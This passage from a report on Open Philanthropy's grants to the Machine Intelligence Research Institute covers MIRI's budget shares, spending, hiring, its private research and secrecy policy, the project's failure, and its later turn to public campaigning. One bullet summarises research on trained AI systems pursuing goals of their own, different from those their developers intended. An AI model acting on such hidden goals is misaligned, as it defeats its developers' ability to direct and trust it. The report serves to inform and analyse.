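Delo's planned contribution may explain the increase from 50% to 60% of MIRI's budget. He was to provide one sixth of the $8.76 million, and Moskovitz and Tuna the rest. If the whole sum was 60% of the budget, the couple's part would have been 50% and Delo's 10%. Open Philanthropy may therefore have kept its old aim of 50% for its main funders and treated Delo as an additional donor. In that case, the couple's share rose to 60% only because they replaced his money.

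This fits the numbers well, but it would have been a lenient way to apply an aim meant to limit MIRI's dependence on one funder. Delo was letting Open Philanthropy decide where his money went, so MIRI already depended on a single decision-maker for 60% of its budget. If Open Philanthropy had lost faith in MIRI, MIRI could have lost both donors at once.

Weaker support from other donors may also have played a part. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that its December 2019 appeal raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. The two previous appeals had raised $947,000 and $2.5 million. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with its policy of keeping most of its research private, or that they could not judge its work without more publications. Open Philanthropy would have had to pay a larger share to keep MIRI growing while such donors held back. But MIRI was not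 in urgent need. It began 2020 with enough cash for 1.2 to 1.4 years, close to its target of 1.25 to 1.5 years.

Other institutions gave much smaller amounts. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, gave $600,000 in 2019 but only $300,000 in 2020, when MIRI had expected another $600,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism managed, gave $100,000 in 2020. In its review of that year, MIRI counted $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from all other donors except Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had therefore supplied about 69% of the support MIRI had received by then.

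MIRI depended much less on Open Philanthropy the next year. ProPublica lists contributions of $25.8 million for 2021, more than three times the 2020 total. If Open Philanthropy paid the remaining $4.38 million in 2021, it provided about 17% of what MIRI received.

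## What MIRI did with the money

Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support, so nobody can trace them to particular projects, and the evidence of what they paid for is MIRI's overall budget and output. From 2018 to 2020, MIRI's yearly spending rose by about $4.1 million and Open Philanthropy's yearly payments rose by about $3 million, so MIRI would probably have grown more slowly without the grants. Much of the growth seems to have gone into research that MIRI kept private.

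### Spending and staff

The table compares MIRI's own figures for its yearly spending, the earliest from MIRI (2018), with the tax filings that ProPublica summarises. The two agree fairly well. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | MIRI's own figure | Expenses in the tax filing | Salaries and wages in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.1 | 2.12 | 1.17 |
| 2018 | about 3.5 | 3.66 | 1.94 |
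| 2019 | around 6 | 6.05 | 3.21 |
| 2020 | slightly above 7.4 | 7.72 | 4.11 |
| 2021 | 6 to 7.5 (forecast) | 6.81 | 3.98 |

In 2020 MIRI spent more than its best guess, mainly because of the pandemic, during which it moved much of its staff out of Berkeley to more rural places.

MIRI spent most of the money on people. Salaries and wages made up a little over half of the expenses in its filings, not counting payroll taxes, benefits and contractors. MIRI's $6.8 million budget for 2020 included about $5.5 million for staff, interns and contractors, and about $0.8 million for rent and other running costs.

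MIRI's best-paid employee in 2020 was Edward Kmett, a prominent developer in the programming language Haskell. He earned $399,839, about three times the pay of Soares, the executive director. MIRI had hired Kmett to pursue his own interest in programming languages that run fast and let people prove things about how a program will behave. He also helped with MIRI's engineering projects and recruiting.

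At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten researchers in two years. It had added two by November 2018, and MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) counted three and predicted six to eight by the end of 2019. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth, due in February, would bring the research team to 20 out of a staff of roughly 30. MIRI planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. It was hiring much more slowly for its older Agent Foundations work than for its newer programme, which is the main reason to think that the extra money went largely to the newer programme.

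### Workshops, fellows and interns

Open Philanthropy's page for the 2019 grant listed four planned activities: alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. The last three were largely ways of finding and training researchers.

The workshops, called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, each lasted four and a half days, and MIRI paid all the participants' expenses. MIRI held the first in February 2018 and seven more that year, which had produced one full-time research hire by late November (MIRI 2018). It ran eight workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. By then most of MIRI's hires and job trials came from the workshops, and some participants had gone to other AI safety organisations.

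In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described how closely the workshops and hiring were connected. He handled participant intake, taught classes and led discussions at the workshops, and did most of the technical interviews for engineering jobs. He spent much of his remaining time on MIRI's private research.

The summer fellows programme served a similar purpose for mathematicians. In 2019 it ended with a writing day, when participants wrote up ideas about alignment for publication. Before the pandemic, MIRI was considering a shorter programme for 2020, but its review of that year did not mention the workshops or the fellows.

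### The private research programme

From 2017, MIRI's largest effort was a set of projects it called its 2017-initiated research directions. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) gives the fullest public description of them. Developers of modern AI systems mostly use gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network little by little to reduce its errors. This can produce a very capable system without anyone understanding how it works. MIRI wanted to find a different foundation for AI that was as widely applicable but designed from the start so that people could see what a system was doing and direct it.

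Two further themes were making parts of an AI system's thinking transparent and putting harder alignment problems into software, where researchers could experiment on them. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell. Soares did not publish the technical details, so outsiders knew the programme's aims and tools but very little about its methods.

Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which meant making people able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians worked out clear concepts, which any student can now learn. He thought people were still similarly confused about ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI system.

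He also warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work. That warning applied to most of Open Philanthropy's advisers. The 2016 grant had been partly a bet that MIRI would move closer to ordinary machine learning, but two years later MIRI was putting its main effort into an alternative to machine learning's foundations. If that alternative had succeeded, the advisers' doubts about the work's relevance to deep learning would have mattered much less, but success required both a scientific breakthrough and developers willing to use it.

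### Why MIRI kept its results private

In the same post, Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. The announcement came less than three months before the 2019 grant.

One of Soares's reasons was that safety research might help people build dangerous AI sooner. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes no computation faster, and MIRI would want to spread insights like that widely. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but the inventors of machine learning relied on it. Soares thought MIRI's insights might resemble either one, and that it would be very hard to tell in advance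 which.

The other reasons were about speed. MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where they did not have to worry about whether an idea was safe to share. Writing for outsiders took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders got much from half-finished ideas. He compared such ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which became far more useful to other physicists once James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations.

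The argument about danger is reasonable but depends on human-level AI being far off. Soares conceded that if deep learning was already close to it, MIRI's ideas were less likely to affect how fast others got there. The argument about speed rested on the researchers' own reports of how they worked best, and MIRI offered no results to show that working in private had helped.

Soares expected the policy to hurt MIRI substantially by making it harder to recruit and raise money and by reducing feedback from outside scientists. He said the policy had become workable partly because money was less of a constraint than before. Large grants from a funder that did not insist on publication presumably made the policy easier to maintain.

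### The donors' complaint

MIRI's December 2019 fundraiser fell well short of its goal, and several donors complained about MIRI's secrecy.

It is unclear how much the policy reduced donations to MIRI. The previous appeal began just after Soares announced the policy and did much better, but donors may not have minded the policy until they had seen a year without many papers. MIRI listed several other possible causes, including changes in US tax law and the lower price of the cryptocurrency ether, in which some of its supporters held their wealth. Its appeals also depended heavily on one to four large donors a year, and this time nobody gave more than $100,000. MIRI said it did not know how much each cause had contributed.

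The same complaint featured prominently in a 2019 review of alignment research by a pseudonymous analyst who assessed AI safety organisations each year for prospective donors. The analyst accepted that some research might have to be secret and that donors should not push researchers into publishing too early. But an organisation might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, so the analyst argued that donors could not just take its word. The analyst also worried that hiding the best work would make the whole field look unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

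MIRI's defenders replied that few outsiders had checked its work even when it was open. That is largely true, but Open Philanthropy was an exception. Its larger 2017 grant had depended on an expert's review of a written-up result, and under the new policy MIRI would produce much less such evidence. MIRI may have shown the committee some private work, though Open Philanthropy did not say so publicly.

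Soares gave outsiders a progress report in MIRI's December 2019 appeal. He wrote that he felt less confused each week, and gave the example of realising that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. But progress had been slower than he expected, and he was disappointed by how much time he had spent improving his own understanding instead of getting results. He expected exciting results "reasonably soon". Two months later, Open Philanthropy recommended the $7.7 million grant.

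### What came out of the research

MIRI did publish some work in these years, although it warned that this was not representative of its research as a whole. Its staff and associates were especially pleased with three pieces:

- "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, dealt with the possibility that a trained AI system might pursue a goal of its own that differs from the one its developers trained it for. Evolution provides a comparison, since it selected people for passing on their genes and they nevertheless use birth control.
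- Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2020, are a mathematical way of describing agents. Older models take the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as given, whereas Garrabrant's lets it depend on how one chooses to divide up the situation.
- Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. That is the normal condition of any reasoner smaller than the world it lives in.

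The first of these was the most clearly relevant to Open Philanthropy's old doubts, because it was about systems produced by machine learning. MIRI reported that it had already led to new research elsewhere. Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019, later wrote a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of which would use existing machine learning methods. *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted a paper on decision theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein. These are respectable results for a small group, but MIRI had put most of its hopes in other work.

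In December 2020 MIRI published Soares's assessment of the private work that had excited him most, the search for an alternative to gradient descent. He wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried out the project badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because they were making too little progress to finish before somebody built human-level AI.

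Some researchers left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others began exploring new ideas. MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most other people's approaches to alignment, so they had no obvious replacement. They considered hosting a wider range of approaches, or committing to a new one if they found one with a real chance of working. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it wanted to have firmer plans to show donors first.

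The announcement came ten months after the second grant, with more than half of the money probably still to come. One advantage of general support is that MIRI could change course without anyone's permission. A hits-based funder expects most of its bets to fail. Soares admitted this failure plainly when he could have let the project end quietly, which is evidence against the suspicion that MIRI was using secrecy to mislead donors. But his statement came with no technical account of what had gone wrong, so researchers elsewhere could learn little from an effort that had occupied much of MIRI's staff for about three years.

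### From research to public campaigning

MIRI (2024) says it began cutting its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. It never carried out the expansion it had planned for those years. Its team was largest in 2020, and its spending fell to a low in 2022. In 2023 it turned to communications and policy. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, was going far too slowly to prevent a catastrophe, and that governments would have to halt work on the most advanced AI. They had also found politicians and the public more receptive to warnings about this danger than they expected.

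This was nearly the opposite of MIRI's strategy when it received the grants. In 2018 Soares had written that MIRI was not trying to influence anyone and that outreach was not its comparative advantage. By 2025 MIRI's main project was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. A second team drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to MIRI (2025), it still supported a small amount of alignment research.

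The change shows in MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which list $3.80 million for outreach, up from $1.76 million in 2024, and $1.76 million for research, down from $3.25 million. MIRI counts most of its policy work as research, so it must have spent less than $1.76 million on alignment in 2025.

MIRI could afford this change largely because of the money it received in 2021. The table below shows figures in millions of dollars, taken from ProPublica up to 2024 and from the audited accounts for 2025.

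| Year | Contributions and grants received | Expenses | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.77 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 6.51 | 15.24 |
| 2025 | 2.29 | 7.66 | 12.37 |

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum among the largest donors, with gifts in 2018 and 2021. MIRI ended 2021 with enough money to cover more than four years of spending. If Open Philanthropy made its last payment that year, the money made little difference to what MIRI could do in 2021 and mostly added to its reserves for later. In that case, the 2020 grant probably helped pay for a public campaign that MIRI had not planned when the committee voted.

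Neither organization has announced another Open Philanthropy grant for MIRI's own work since 2020. A grant on the earlier scale is unlikely for 2022 to 2024, when MIRI received less from all its donors combined over the three years than Open Philanthropy had given it in 2020 alone. Neither has explained why the funding stopped. MIRI had no great need of money for several years and ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. Open Philanthropy may also have lost interest after the private research failed, or disliked the new strategy, but there is no public evidence for either. In 2024 MIRI said it did not know how many of its 2019 funders would support its communications and policy work.

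MIRI appealed for $6 million in December 2025 and received part of it. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, 62% of it from people who had given before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where MIRI (2025) also posted its appeal, a commenter asked for a list of projects and their costs. A MIRI employee replied that the lack of a complete list was not due to secrecy.

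Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, nearly as much as the 2019 and 2020 grants combined. These gifts and the appeal roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz and his wife had funded both earlier grants through Open Philanthropy, but MIRI credited this gift to him alone and did not mention Coefficient Giving or give his reasons. MIRI's list of donors of at least $500,000 includes Open Philanthropy but has no separate entry for Moskovitz, so it is unclear whether Coefficient Giving was involved in the decision.
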